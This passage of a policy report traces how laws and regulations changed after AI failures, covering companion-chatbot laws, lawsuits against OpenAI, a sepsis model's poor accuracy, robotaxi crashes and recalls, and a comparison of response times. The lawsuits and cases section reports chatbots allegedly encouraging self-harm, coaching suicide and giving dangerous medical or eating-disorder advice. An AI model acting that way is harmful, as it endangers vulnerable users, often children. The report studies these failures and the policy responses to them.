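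SB 243 was originally stricter. Legislators replaced outside audits with self-reporting and exempted some smart speakers and video games, as a California Legislature analysis notes, and several child safety groups withdrew their support. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called the final law "basically a Nothing Burger". Wolffe reports in *Following teen suicides, companion chatbots will need to refer CA users* that campaigners, including Raine's parents, had urged Newsom to sign a stronger bill, AB 1064. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, violence or disordered eating, ArcaMax reports. Newsom vetoed it but promised to work on another law the next year.

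### Broader laws and lawsuits in 2026

Newsom signed California's second chatbot law, SB 1119, on September 10, 2026, eleven months after the first, SB 243. The new law, named after Adam Raine, limits the time minors can spend with companion chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported it. From July 2027, operators must also assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and submit to independent audits (official summary, published by CalMatters, 2026). The law removes SB 243's separate duties towards known minors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1119*, listed "several high-profile incidents" of self-harm and suicide among the reasons for the bill.

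A risk assessment can find errors that no newspaper has reported, so it is closer to a general fix than a crisis message is. What it finds depends on which harms the company has to look for. In the June 2026 draft, described in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), these included any reasonably foreseeable physical harm, which would cover harm from a wrong dose. That draft also barred chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat children, with some exceptions. An earlier version, summarised in another California Legislature analysis, had barred all health advice to children, as well as encouragement of disordered eating. A ban on all health advice would prevent some dangerous answers, but it could also stop a chatbot from telling a child with a severe allergic reaction to call an ambulance. SB 1119's safety duties concern children, so they would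 not have helped the 60-year-old man who ate bromide.

Legislators in 37 states introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). By September, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, though nine of the laws don't take effect until 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to AI and to respond to signs of suicide or self-harm, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Several also require a response to other dangers, including eating disorders and violence. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further steps when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis, which comes closer to addressing the problem Raine's parents described.

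Some laws stop chatbots from claiming professional qualifications they don't have. Colorado's covers dietitians and health care providers as well as therapists. But Tessa's advice would have been just as bad for Maxwell without such a claim. Tobey and colleagues also list at least eight state laws about mental health chatbots, including those in Illinois, Nevada and Utah. In November, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed outright bans in Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

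New York had an early companion chatbot law and added a stricter one on October 28, 2026. From January 1, 2027, the new law will prohibit a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots when they talk to children, including flattery, encouragement of secrecy and suggestions that the chatbot has emotions. The rules cover the product's design as well as its response to a crisis. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) that some of the categories are so broad that it is unclear where ordinary conversation ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

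States have also turned to older laws. On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, accusing it of hiding serious risks from the public (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, helps users plan violence, coaches people to kill themselves and gives dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies.

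These suits rely on consumer protection laws, which forbid companies to deceive customers about any product, so they could cover medical advice, which SB 243 leaves out. The states still have to prove their claims, and the Associated Press notes that the incidents they describe may all predate OpenAI's release of its version for teenagers. A win could force OpenAI to change ChatGPT or pay large penalties, but it would not by itself give other companies a standard for safe medical answers.

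### Rules for clinicians

The famous cases changed the rules for products far more than the rules for clinicians. Clinicians already had duties of competence, confidentiality and consent, much as lawyers had Rule 11. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license US doctors, advised in spring 2024 that doctors who use AI remain responsible for the care they give. This advice came months before Garcia sued, and it covered AI tools doctors use rather than chatbots their patients use at home.

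The Illinois Act is the main exception among these examples. Its limits on therapists did not come from any of the three famous failures, none of which involved a therapist who had let AI write a treatment plan. Legislators set out to stop chatbots from acting as therapists and seem to have regulated human therapists' use of AI at the same time, before a failure of that kind had been widely reported. The Act's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so its limits on AI apply to psychologists, counsellors and social workers but apparently not to psychiatrists.

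Neither the Illinois Act nor SB 243 requires clinicians to take AI training. Clinicians can easily use an existing appointment to ask patients where they get health information, as the bromide report advises, but no licensing board has to enforce this advice. Asking a random sample of doctors each year whether they bring up chatbots with patients would show whether the advice has become a professional norm.

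### A failure without a famous victim

Hospitals had an earlier warning about their own AI tools. Epic, which supplies electronic records to many US hospitals, sells a model that predicts sepsis. The model calculates a score from the patient's record every 15 minutes, and a high score can trigger an alert. Hundreds of hospitals used it, but little independent evidence showed how well it worked. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

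The researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%. They compared these cases with the model's scores, using an alert threshold within the range that Epic recommended.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Stays in which the model would have raised an alert | 6,971 (18% of all stays) |
| Alerted stays in which the patient developed sepsis | 843 (12% of alerted stays) |
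| Sepsis cases the model missed | 1,709 (67% of sepsis cases) |
| Sepsis cases it found in which clinicians had not given antibiotics in time | 183 (7% of sepsis cases) |

The model would have raised about seven false alarms for every correct one and missed two thirds of sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues also calculated the area under the curve, which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

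The study covered only one hospital system, and other hospitals have different patients and record sepsis differently. Epic objected that the study had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. The objection is fair for Michigan's exact figures, but it also implies that a hospital could not safely rely on the model as delivered.

The medical and technology press covered the study, though it never became as widely known as the Raine case. In October 2022, sixteen months after the study appeared, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use. This advice went further than lowering an alert threshold would have, because local training and testing can reveal many kinds of error, including ones that did not occur in Michigan.

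The evidence on hospital practice is mixed. In a 2023 survey of US hospitals, about 65% used predictive models, and most of those got them from the company that supplied their records system (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025, *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*). Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias. Two years after the Michigan study, more than a third of the hospitals with models did not report the kind of local test that had exposed the sepsis model's errors. The survey has no comparable figures from before the study, so it cannot show how many of the hospitals that tested their models would have done so anyway.

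## How have crashes changed the rules for automated vehicles?

A state can order a company's driverless cars off its roads, whereas medical boards have little power over a chatbot that a patient uses at home. With driver assistance, software steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. In driverless operation, software does all the driving under set conditions, such as particular roads and weather, and nobody in the car has to be ready to take over.

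At the US federal level, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and makes recommendations, but it cannot write rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards and oversees recalls. For automated vehicles, a recall often means only a software update. The states decide whether a company may run driverless cars.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

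On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. According to the NTSB, she had been looking at her phone throughout the trip. She looked back at the road about one second before the impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Carl Macrae studied this crash in detail.

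The software detected Herzberg but kept reclassifying her, so it failed to predict her path, according to investigators' documents reported by Streetsblog (2019). Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The investigators also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators weakly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works, and they faulted Arizona for its light oversight of testing.

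Teaching the software to recognise a person pushing a bicycle would have fixed only one kind of error. Supervising operators better is closer to a general fix, because an attentive operator can catch many kinds of software error, including unforeseen ones. But this works only in test cars, because a driverless car has no operator.

Uber stopped its tests after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there eight days later. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh at the end of the year, according to Claims Journal's *Fatal Self-Driving Uber Crash Prompts Call for Tighter Oversight* (2019). Prosecutors did not charge the company. In 2019 Ford, General Motors and Toyota formed a consortium with SAE International, an engineering society. Its first guidance, on how to choose, train and supervise test drivers, appeared in November 2019, the same month as the NTSB's findings.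 The timing makes a connection with the Tempe crash plausible, though other companies had their own reasons to worry about inattentive drivers.

Federal regulators did less. ISHN reports that the NTSB issued six recommendations. One was that NHTSA should require a safety plan from every company that wanted to test on public roads, and check whether the plan was adequate. NHTSA promised to review the advice but left such plans voluntary. In 2021 it began requiring companies to report crashes, which gives regulators information only after a crash has happened.

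California's first rules for driverless cars took effect on April 2, 2018, fifteen days after Herzberg's death in Tempe. The state had approved them in February, before the crash, so a researcher who dated them only by when they took effect could mistake them for a response to it. The rules required training and a good driving record for test drivers, a plan for dealing with police and firefighters, and a description of the conditions each car could handle. They excluded vehicles over 10,000 pounds.

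### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, was in trouble before its famous crash. In August 2023 a state commission allowed it to carry paying passengers in San Francisco at all hours. Within days its cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire engine. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. It didn't want to do either, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators.

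The DMV had used its stronger power once before, against Pony.ai. One of the company's test cars hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021. NHTSA traced the crash to tiny rounding errors that had shut down the driving software. Pony.ai recalled three vehicles to correct the code, and NHTSA accepted the fix.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise showed officials a video of the crash but allegedly paused it before the dragging.

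The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, twenty-two days after the crash. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists the legal grounds, which include unsafe vehicles and misrepresenting safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver. As with the lawyers in *Mata*, the authorities could act under existing rules, and what the company did after the error made its position worse. Because the DMV relied on both the driving and the disclosure, nobody can say whether Cruise would have kept its driverless permits if it had been fully candid.

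In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software behaved after a collision. The patch addressed the dragging but did not restore officials' trust. Cruise never regained permission to run without a driver in California, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

### Xiaomi in China, 2025

In the best-known Chinese case, on March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 kilometres per hour on an expressway in Anhui province with its driver-assistance software on. Roadworks had closed its lane. According to Xiaomi, the software detected the obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow down, and the driver took over. The car hit a concrete barrier a few seconds after the warning and caught fire, and the three young women inside died.

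On April 16, eighteen days later, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called in the carmakers and told them to test their assistance software thoroughly, explain its limits and stop exaggerating what it could do. According to press accounts of the meeting, companies could no longer advertise "autonomous driving" or test unfinished features on customers, and they would need approval for software updates that changed how a car drives.

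The ministry had prepared a policy before the crash, much as Congress had before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. On February 28, a month earlier, the ministry and China's market regulator had issued a joint notice on advertising, recalls and software updates for such cars. The crash probably made carmakers take the notice more seriously, and gave the ministry a reason to insist on it.

The instructions on advertising address a problem that extends well beyond roadworks, because a driver who believes the car can drive itself will be slow to react to any failure. But even if the software has an honest name, an attentive driver has only a few seconds to avoid a barrier. In September 2025 the ministry proposed a mandatory standard for driver assistance, planned to start in 2027, which includes requirements for monitoring the driver's attention. Another standard, also due to apply from 2027, requires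 door handles that work mechanically after a crash. These would help people trapped in a burning car, whether software or a human had been driving.

### Waymo in 2025 and 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, became by far the largest US robotaxi operator after Cruise's collapse. Its most embarrassing failure of 2025, which involved no crash, came on December 20, when a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company take its cars off the streets. Waymo later updated its software to handle dark traffic lights better.

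By then Waymo had started carrying passengers on freeways, where its cars kept driving into lanes that road crews had closed. The table combines NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted in July, with figures from a second filing in November, as reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

| Dates in 2026 | Entries into closed freeway lanes | Waymo's response |
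|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | 6, in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars dealt with planned closures |
| May 18 | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software from June 16 |
| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | Updated the software on November 6 |
| November 9 | 3 | Stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide; no final fix yet |

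In April, Waymo's cars drove past signs that closed a ramp. In May, cars drove between cones on a freeway, either because the software did not recognise the construction zone or because it gave priority to avoiding something else. A fix for missed ramp signs would not necessarily have helped in May. The broader June update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and made a car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had already entered one.

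A passenger's video helped make the May failures public. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) includes the rider's description of a car that "blasted through cones" while police sirens sounded. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on June 25 and started bringing passengers back at the end of July.

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and a video of the attempt spread widely. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered work zones, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The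 department announced the ban on November 17. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority.

Waymo filed two recalls on November 19. The first, over closed lanes, covers 4,488 vehicles, and for now the only complete protection is to keep them off freeways. A November 6 update was supposed to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but Wilkins (2026) notes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that three cars drove into a coned-off area days later. The second recall followed a collision at an intersection, where a car had obeyed an officer's hand signals until something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for this problem before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

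Waymo's cars entered roadworks again after the June update, so the update clearly did not remove the problem. Roadworks come in many layouts, and a fix built from thirteen examples may miss others. The update may still have made entries rarer per mile. Waymo's fleet grew between the two recalls, and nobody outside the company can calculate the rate without knowing how many freeway miles its cars drove.

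Waymo had a similar experience with school buses. In December 2025 it filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) with NHTSA because its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's update had worked. Most of the violations it was examining had happened after Waymo said the update was in place.

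By the summer of 2026 Waymo had issued six recalls, including ones concerning floods, utility poles, chains and gates, and towed vehicles, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. Recalls tend to be this specific because the company has to describe a particular defect and a remedy for it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect in the flood recall as the possibility that a car on a faster road would slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. Waymo may well have made wider changes to its software at the same time, but the recall filings do not commit it to any.

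### A good average and a known hazard

Waymo reports that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians. No one was hurt in the November incidents on Route 101, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from any of the closed-lane entries in its second filing.

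Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026) that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so the cars that drove many of Waymo's past miles may differ from those on the road today. He also thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people if companies want to expand. That is a claim about what the public will accept, and a smaller improvement could still be worthwhile.

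The figures are also weak evidence about safety at freeway roadworks. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025 and paused them in May, so most of the 270 million miles were probably driven on ordinary streets. Even a perfect freeway average could hide a serious problem with one uncommon situation. People work on foot in closed lanes, and a car that enters at speed could kill several of them. Waymo had known about the problem since April, and a company with a good overall record can still be asked to correct a danger it knows about.

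Because of the ban, some passengers who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway will now travel with a human driver. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways as well, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. Nobody has published the figures needed to check this. The people at risk also differ, since passengers choose to get into the car but road workers have no say in whether it enters their lane. Any harm from the ban is limited because Waymo's cars still run on California's other streets.

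### What California changed, clause by clause

In 2023 California's DMV could have stopped Waymo only by suspending or revoking a permit. In 2026 it could restrict freeway driving without suspending or revoking the permit, because California had rewritten its rules. California passed AB 1777 in 2024 after San Francisco's public safety officials complained about robotaxis. The DMV published draft regulations that August and adopted the final version on April 28, 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the regulations.

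The table matches the main clauses with earlier events. The Assembly's background paper states the connection for the clauses on targeted limits, reports of stalled cars and reports of hard braking. The other matches are inferences from the timing and from the complaints that led to AB 1777.

| Clause | Event or gap behind it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| **AB 1777 (2024)** | | |
| Emergency phone line and voice link in the car | Stalled cars in San Francisco, 2023 | Any hazard that a responder notices and reports |
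| Remote staff can immobilise a car, and responders can have it moved | Cars that blocked emergency crews, 2023 | Mainly cars in the wrong place |
| Officials can declare temporary no-go zones | Cars that blocked emergency crews, 2023 | Any emergency that officials know about |
| Police can issue notices of noncompliance | No driver to ticket | Any traffic violation that an officer sees |
| **DMV regulations (2026)** | | |
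| Targeted limits on fleet size, area, road type, hours or weather | Cruise's disruptions, August 2023 | Any hazard |
| Reports of stalled cars | Activists' traffic cones, 2023; power cut, December 2025 | One type of failure, whatever its cause |
| Reports of hard braking | Rear-end collisions with Cruise cars | One type of failure, in test vehicles only |
| Crash reports from commercial fleets | Gap in the 2018 rules | Any crash |
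| Test mileage and a safety case before each new permit | No single event | Any hazard that testing or analysis reveals |
| Training and licences for remote staff | No single event | Any problem that reaches remote staff |

No clause in the new rules deals specifically with a car that moves after hitting someone. The closest is the requirement that manufacturers describe how a car reaches a safe stop after a system failure, since the Cruise robotaxi dragged the pedestrian while trying to pull over. But its software carried out the wrong manoeuvre for the situation rather than breaking down. The rules respond much more clearly to the blocked streets of that summer than to the Cruise crash.

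This may be because the two problems needed different remedies. The DMV could already act against a dangerous car or a misleading company, but it had no way to respond to repeated smaller failures. San Francisco's officials had been complaining about those since at least January 2023, after a series of calls to the city's emergency number about cars that blocked traffic for minutes to hours. A pattern of smaller failures seems to have mattered alongside the single dramatic event, as with the AI incidents that Richards and colleagues studied.

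Six and a half months after adopting the targeted limits, the DMV used them to restrict Waymo on freeways because of construction zones, a hazard the rules do not mention. A company can ask the DMV to lift a limit by submitting data on how it has corrected the deficiency, and the DMV has set Waymo a very similar condition. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV also wants proof that the cars can handle hazards other than construction zones, including emergency vehicles.

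The safety case requirement goes furthest beyond addressing past events. The manufacturer must present a structured argument, with evidence, that its hardware, software and operations are safe. The NTSB wanted NHTSA to demand a similar plan after Tempe, more than six years earlier. Its effectiveness depends heavily on what the company thinks to include and how hard the DMV examines it. Light vehicles must also complete 50,000 miles at each stage of testing. A rare hazard might never appear in about that distance, so the mileage requirement is better at catching common errors.

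Other clauses are weaker than they look. A notice of noncompliance carries no set penalty. The company itself sends the notice to the DMV, normally within 72 hours, and the police don't have to send a copy, so the DMV may not know if one goes missing. The deadline drops to 24 hours if an officer marks the notice for priority review because the car seemed dangerous. The requirement to report hard braking came out of an investigation into Cruise's commercial and test cars, but it applies only to vehicles with a testing permit, so most of Waymo's passenger trips would produce no such data.

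More than a year before the power cut of December 2025, AB 1777 required an emergency phone line, but companies did not need to have one until July 1, 2026. The rule would have helped during the power cut, when a dispatcher waited 53 minutes. Staff must now answer within 30 seconds. The DMV had begun writing its regulations almost sixteen months before the power cut, so the event could have influenced only the later drafts.

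Answering the phone quickly does not by itself clear a street. On July 4, 2026, three days after the phone line became compulsory, disabled Waymo cars probably contributed to heavy congestion in San Francisco, and the mayor asked the state for more rules on large events. The no-go zones should be more effective in such cases, because companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes of an official's message. But an official has to send that message, and probably wouldn't for ordinary roadworks that nobody treats as an emergency.

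The 2026 regulations also loosened some limits. They allow driverless trucks over 10,000 pounds, which California had kept off its roads since 2018, although these need ten times the test mileage of lighter vehicles. Companies no longer have to file yearly reports on how often the software or a test driver switched off automated mode. The decision to allow trucks was not a response to a crash. When regulators revise rules after a series of failures, industries can also seek unrelated changes.

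### Texas and the federal government

Texas had let companies run driverless cars without a special permit and barred its cities from regulating them. A law passed in 2025, SB 2807, requires companies to get authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department before they carry passengers or goods without a driver. The department wrote the detailed rules, and the requirement took effect in May 2026. A company must state that its vehicles can obey traffic laws and stop safely if the software fails, and must give emergency services a plan for dealing with the vehicles. The department can restrict or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

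That last power covers any hazard, as California's targeted limits do. Texas adopted it before federal authorities took up Waymo's trouble with school buses in Austin. But most of the evidence for an authorisation comes from the company's own statements, so Texas regulators are likely to discover an unknown fault only after the cars are on the road.

Federal rule-making has instead aimed to make vehicles without a steering wheel or driver's seat easier to sell. In September 2025 NHTSA announced that it planned to propose three changes in 2026 to standards that assume a human driver, covering gear displays, windscreen wipers and demisters, and lights. Vehicles without driver controls may not need some of this equipment. The changes do not respond to any of the crashes described here or require a company to show that its software drives safely.

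Congress may add rules closer to California's. In July 2026 Kevin Mullin, a representative from the San Francisco area, introduced a bill that would require robotaxi companies nationwide to communicate better with emergency crews and local officials, Barmann reports. San Francisco's mayor supports it. The bill would also cover cities that have not yet had problems with blocked streets, but better communication during emergencies would not have kept Waymo's cars out of the closed lanes in Phoenix.

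## How long does each kind of response take?

Emergency measures usually come within five weeks of the first publicity about a famous AI failure. Rules that bind a whole state or industry take a year or more, and training requirements often never come. The table compares five AI failures with two older cases: the death of Libby Zion, an 18-year-old hospital patient, in 1984, and the "flash crash" of US share prices in 2010.

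In cells with two times, the first is measured from the event and the second from publicity. Each time ends when someone adopts a measure, even if it takes effect later, except in Xiaomi's last cell, which uses a planned starting date. "None" means that no clearly dated example turned up, which doesn't prove that nobody acted. The figures are upper limits because less publicised measures may have come earlier.

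| Case | Event; publicity | First emergency measure | First written guidance | First training requirement | First binding general rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* | March 1, 2023; May 27, 2023 | 90 days / 3 days | 17 / 14 months | 25 / 22 months | 37 / 34 months |
| Tessa | October 2022; late May 2023 | 7 months / under 1 day | None | None | None |
| Chatbot suicides | February 2024; October 22, 2024 | 8 months / same day | 16 / 8 months | None | 20 / 12 months |
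| Cruise | October 2, 2023; October 24, 2023 | 22 days / same day | None | 31 / 30 months | 31 / 30 months |
| Xiaomi | March 29, 2025; April 1, 2025 | 18 / 15 days | Issued before the crash | None | Planned for 2027, at least 21 months |
| Libby Zion | March 1984; 1986 | None | 4 / 2 years | None | New York: 4½ / 2 years; national: 19 / 17 years |
| Flash crash | May 6, 2010; same day | 35 days | None | None | 25 months |

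For *Mata*, the emergency measure is Judge Starr's standing order, and the guidance is the American Bar Association's opinion. The binding rule is New York's Part 161, which the state's courts adopted on March 25, 2026, according to Russo Law's *New York's Part 161* (2026). The suicide row starts with Sewell Setzer's death. Its emergency measure is Character.AI's new protections, its guidance is the psychologists' advisory on adolescents, and its binding rule is California's SB 243.

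Cruise's last two entries both come from regulations the California DMV announced in April 2026. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) explains that, besides training for remote staff, the rules require manufacturers to support training for emergency crews. Counting AB 1777, which California passed in 2024, would cut the 31 months by at least half. But that law responded mainly to blocked streets, and police could not issue violation notices under it until July 2026.

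The training entry for *Mata* is the least impressive. In April 2025 New Jersey's supreme court approved a requirement that lawyers take one credit in technology every two years (New Jersey Courts, *Attorney Responsibilities as to Cybersecurity & Emerging Technologies*, 2025). It cited the risks of AI but not *Mata*. The formal order came a year later, and lawyers have until the end of 2027 to comply, 55 months after the *Times* story. The credit is one hour out of 24. Its definition in New Jersey Courts' *Notice and Order* (2026) also covers cybersecurity and electronic evidence, so a lawyer could apparently meet the requirement without studying AI.

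### Event or publicity

Counting from publicity cuts the time to the first response to *Mata* from 90 days to three. A judge in Texas could hardly respond to a New York filing he had not heard about, so three days is the fairer measure of how fast judges reacted. McGuireWoods' *Texas Judge’s Mandate on Generative Artificial Intelligence Provides Lawyers Job Security* reports that Avianca's lawyers wrote to the court on April 26 to question whether the cases existed, and counting from that letter gives 34 days. The starting date hardly matters for slow responses such as New York's rule, which took about three years whichever date is used.

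The choice of starting point matters most for Tessa. The charity withdrew the chatbot within a day of Sharon Maxwell's public complaint, but about seven months after another campaigner had reported its advice on "healthy" snacks. The longer delay mattered more to people who used Tessa that winter.

For the suicides, the response time also depends on which death you count from. California's governor signed SB 243 about 20 months after Setzer died and six months after Adam Raine died. The six months are not really a response time, because the bill was introduced before Raine died.

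Cruise's publicity date poses a different problem, because California's suspension of its permits produced much of the publicity. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) measured risk from press-based records in the AI Incident Database and found that this measure rose after the suspension, while the state's crash records show Cruise's collisions falling to almost nothing. The measure rose because the suspension drew more coverage. "Same day" in the table is therefore close to meaningless, and 22 days is the figure to use.

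### Libby Zion and doctors' working hours

Zion entered a New York hospital in March 1984 with a high fever and died within hours. Residents, doctors in training, had treated her during 36-hour shifts, and the senior doctor responsible never saw her. Her father, a newspaper columnist, campaigned for change. In 1986 a grand jury declined to charge anyone but criticised the long hours and the lack of supervision.

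Bertrand Bell, a professor of medicine, chaired the committee that turned the criticism into rules that capped work at 80 hours a week and 24 hours a shift and required senior doctors to be present. In *Reconsideration of the New York State Laws*, Bell (2003) recalls looking for a number of hours that "might be acceptable to the establishment". The state proposed the rules in August 1987, filed them a year later and put them into force on July 1, 1989.

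Hospitals sued, arguing partly that they could not find enough extra staff. Kahn (1989), in *Hospital Ass'n v. Axelrod*, rejected the challenge that October, noting that hospitals could also rearrange their schedules. Several hospitals in New York City followed the 24-hour limit before the rules required it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. Is First State to Limit Hours for Interns, Residents*.

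The national limits took much longer. In March 1988 an association of medical colleges advised hospitals to limit residents to 80 hours a week (the guidance in the table). The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which approves training programmes, adopted common requirements in 1992, but these only required each programme to set its own policy on hours. Some specialties had stricter limits. Residents could still work 96 hours a week or more under what GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, called "compromise guidelines".

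After 17 years of little movement on residents' hours, campaigners petitioned the federal workplace safety agency in 2001 to limit them, and a member of Congress introduced a bill to do the same. *A Dialogue with the Resident Education Community* (Philibert, 2002) reports that ACGME set up a working group that September and gave 80-hour limits preliminary approval the following June. Final approval came in February 2003 (*New graduate standards limit residents' hours*, 2003), 17 months after ACGME set up the group.

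Even after the limits were adopted, many hospitals broke them. ACGME records that in 2002, thirteen years after New York's limits took effect, inspectors found violations at more than 60% of the state's 118 teaching hospitals. Bell says the state did not enforce the limits vigorously until about 1998. He also complained that the council had addressed working hours but ignored supervision, the grand jury's main concern. Most experts now think a dangerous combination of two drugs killed Zion. A senior doctor at her bedside might have noticed it, however tired the residents were.

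### The flash crash

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell more than 600 points in about five minutes and quickly recovered. The chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Mary Schapiro, called in the heads of the exchanges the following week. By May 18 they had agreed on a circuit breaker, a rule that stops trading in a share for five minutes if its price has moved by 10% in the previous five minutes. The SEC published the proposal that day (SEC, 2010). The public had ten days to comment, and the SEC approved the rule on June 10.

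City AM's *SEC approves circuit breaker rules to ease flash crash fears* noted that nobody had yet explained the crash. Regulators could act anyway because a pause slows any sudden price move, whatever its cause. They also began with a six-month pilot for only the 500 shares in one index, which the SEC extended to a larger group in September. On May 31, 2012, the SEC approved a longer-term replacement that prevents trades outside a set price band, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Rules Related to ‘Flash Crash’* (2012). The rule that took 35 days was therefore temporary, and its replacement took 25 months, not far from the 31 months California took after the Cruise crash.

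### Why some responses are fast and others slow

Almost all the fastest responses came from people or organizations that already had the power to act alone. A charity could switch off its chatbot, a judge could set rules for his own courtroom, and California could suspend a permit. Uber stopped its tests within nine days of the death in Tempe. No single person or institution could end residents' long shifts, because every teaching hospital relied on them. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* similarly contrasts automated vehicles, which identifiable companies control, with deepfakes, which anonymous users make. But emergency powers do little to speed up general rules. California suspended Cruise's permit after three weeks, then took another 30 months to revise its regulations.

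An existing duty can make punishment faster and rule-making slower. Judge Castel fined Mata's lawyers under existing rules less than four months after the bad filing. Because those rules already applied, many lawyers saw no need for new ones. As late as January 2026, a New York court committee considered the existing rules strong enough, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026). Companion chatbots had no comparable rules, and California passed a law within a year of the first lawsuit, which fits this explanation, though legislatures and courts differ in many other ways.

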